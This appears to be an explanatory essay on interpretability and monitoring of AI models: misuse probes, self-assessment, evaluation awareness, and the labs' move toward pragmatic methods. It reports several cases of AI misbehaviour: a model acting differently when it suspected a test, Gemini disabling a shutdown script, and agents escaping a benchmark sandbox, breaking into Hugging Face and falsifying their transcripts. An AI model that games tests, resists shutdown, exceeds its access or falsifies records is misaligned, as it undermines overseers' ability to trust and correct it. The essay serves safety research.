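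*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system takes one-fortieth as much compute to run as the newer classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. That is 500 refusals per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 for the previous defense. Some of the 500 may be correct, so the system mistakenly refuses at most 0.05% of traffic.

The probe alone does not explain the whole saving. UNU's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary from the United Nations University, says that it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. With a free probe and an unchanged second stage, costs would fall to 0.055 of the original, which is an 18-fold saving. A 40-fold saving means 0.025 of the original, so the second stage must also cost less than half as much as before:

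0.025 / 0.055 ≈ 0.45

This fits the summary's statement that a probe and a small classifier together outperformed a larger classifier. In the final decision, the probe gets 55% of the weight and the second classifier gets 45%.

Google also uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and its deployment drew on research into how to make them reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes on requests related to cyberattacks, including long conversations and attacks that adapted to the defense. New probe designs handled the long conversations, but the probes worked well across different situations only if researchers also trained them on varied data. Pairing the probes with a language model that reads the suspicious cases gave the best accuracy and required little computation.

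Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked Claude to assess each conversation for misuse right after responding. Like probes, this takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

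A false positive rate of 1% is still high when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1 conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. A monitor like this therefore needs a second check, as the probes do.

Companies have good evidence that probes work for these uses, because they can label conversations and count the probes' errors. But a probe outputs a number without explaining it, so its success is little evidence for tools that try to describe what a model is thinking.

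### Interpretability in system cards

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it were less aware of being tested. They used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, then subtracted that direction to steer the model. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction.

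The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can have side effects that look like misalignment. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such experiments. One control is to subtract random vectors of the same length and see whether misaligned behavior rises just as much. Still, the result was a good reason to doubt the 0% figure.

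The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports how often the model seemed to recognize a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' output connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

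| Model | Transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety but offers little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose Mythos misbehaved in 1% of the transcripts where it suspected a test and in 5% of the others. The audit would then report

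0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 5% ≈ 3.3%

although the rate without any suspicion would be 5%. If suspicion made no difference, the audit would be accurate. The 43% is compatible with both. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help to distinguish them, because it changes the awareness and measures what happens.

The judge's scores also depend on whether the tools can connect a thought to a choice. Similar tools did not help Karvonen's team predict which edits would change a model's behavior. A score of 6 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the thought caused the choice.

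Neither finding stopped a release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newer model on November 9. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone.) For a score like 43% to influence a release, the company would have to decide beforehand what score is too high and how it would respond.

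### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which includes Nanda and colleagues, announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead practice "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). The statement's main example was the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

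The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and the team saw no sign that these would disappear. Backup pathways make the results of interventions hard to interpret. Agents complicate this further because their behavior depends on random sampling and many rounds of tool use. Neel Nanda, the post's first author, had already become pessimistic. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with him, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

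The team also regretted how it had measured progress. For much of 2024, it tried to improve the trade-off between an autoencoder's sparsity and its reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. It learned more from trying autoencoders on actual tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

The team now wants each project to have a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task with a checkable result. These examples come from the statement:

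| Long-term goal | Proxy task on current models | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress test awareness in a model that has it | Whether behavior that depended on the awareness changes |
| Find evidence that a model is scheming | Play an auditing game | Whether investigators find the planted goal |
| Tell misaligned behavior from harmless behavior that looks similar | Investigate a model that resists shutdown | Whether the suspected cause, when changed, changes the behavior |

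A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress on the long-term goal. The team warns against optimizing too hard for the proxy. For example, a lie detector that flags only statements like "I should lie now" in a model's writing could score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep checking whether success on the proxy still indicates progress toward the goal.

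DeepMind's other rule is to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve activations. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

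According to DeepMind, researchers on Lindsey's team at Anthropic explore an interesting behavior freely until they understand it, and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful but thinks most researchers need tighter limits, such as two weeks to find out whether an idea is working.

### Anthropic's shift to near-term safety work

A year later, Anthropic's team had moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Fully understanding them had proven difficult, and the team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

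AI companies use interpretability on their own models partly because a model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also done harm, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to find out why.

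Tools that translate activations into text have advanced further than work toward the complete account, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. But Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. More generally, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

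This caution is justified, because the evidence for interpretability tools is weakest for the uses companies most want. Probes for misuse have known compute requirements and error rates, but other methods that need little compute can do much of the same work. Reading a model's text can't replace interpretability tools for finding thoughts the model never writes down, but researchers can't score a tool directly on those thoughts and have to look for indirect support. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check hypotheses about Claude Opus 4.6 that came from their natural language autoencoders.

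An incident at OpenAI shows why investigators might want evidence beyond text. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

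Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, as far as the reports show. Reading them might not have revealed more. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. If OpenAI is right, monitoring written reasoning, a simpler method, would have been enough in this case. The falsified transcripts are a reason to expect that it won't always be enough.

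### Researchers who still want the full mechanism

Many researchers still work on complete reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists Chris Olah, Leo Gao, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq among them and estimates their number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The two approaches overlap, and Sharkey is listed under both.

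One commenter on DeepMind's statement argued that nobody can plan the most important scientific breakthroughs by working backwards from their benefits. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. A rule that research must pay off within ten years might have excluded their work. Nanda and colleagues reply that this might be true, and that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research. They disagree among themselves about how much, but they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

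The headcounts partly support this reply, at least for 2025. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic's team has also moved towards short-term work, because it was about what one more researcher should do, which depends on what other researchers are doing.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how DeepMind measures progress. Interpretability research requires work that methods like prompting don't, so if researchers judge both by the same practical results, only the projects that beat the baseline will survive, whether or not they explain how the model works. The essay gives the natural language autoencoder as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

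This is a fair criticism of the tool, but it applies less well to DeepMind's proposal, which allows proxy tasks that test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know how a model refuses requests can predict the effect of removing a particular direction from its activations, and that prediction may be wrong. DeepMind and its critics still disagree about research that doesn't yet produce such predictions, which DeepMind would usually drop after a few weeks and its critics would fund for years.

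Companies may still be interested in the more ambitious work. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, researchers could skip much of the work of finding readable units, but they would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of those neurons combine to produce a single word.
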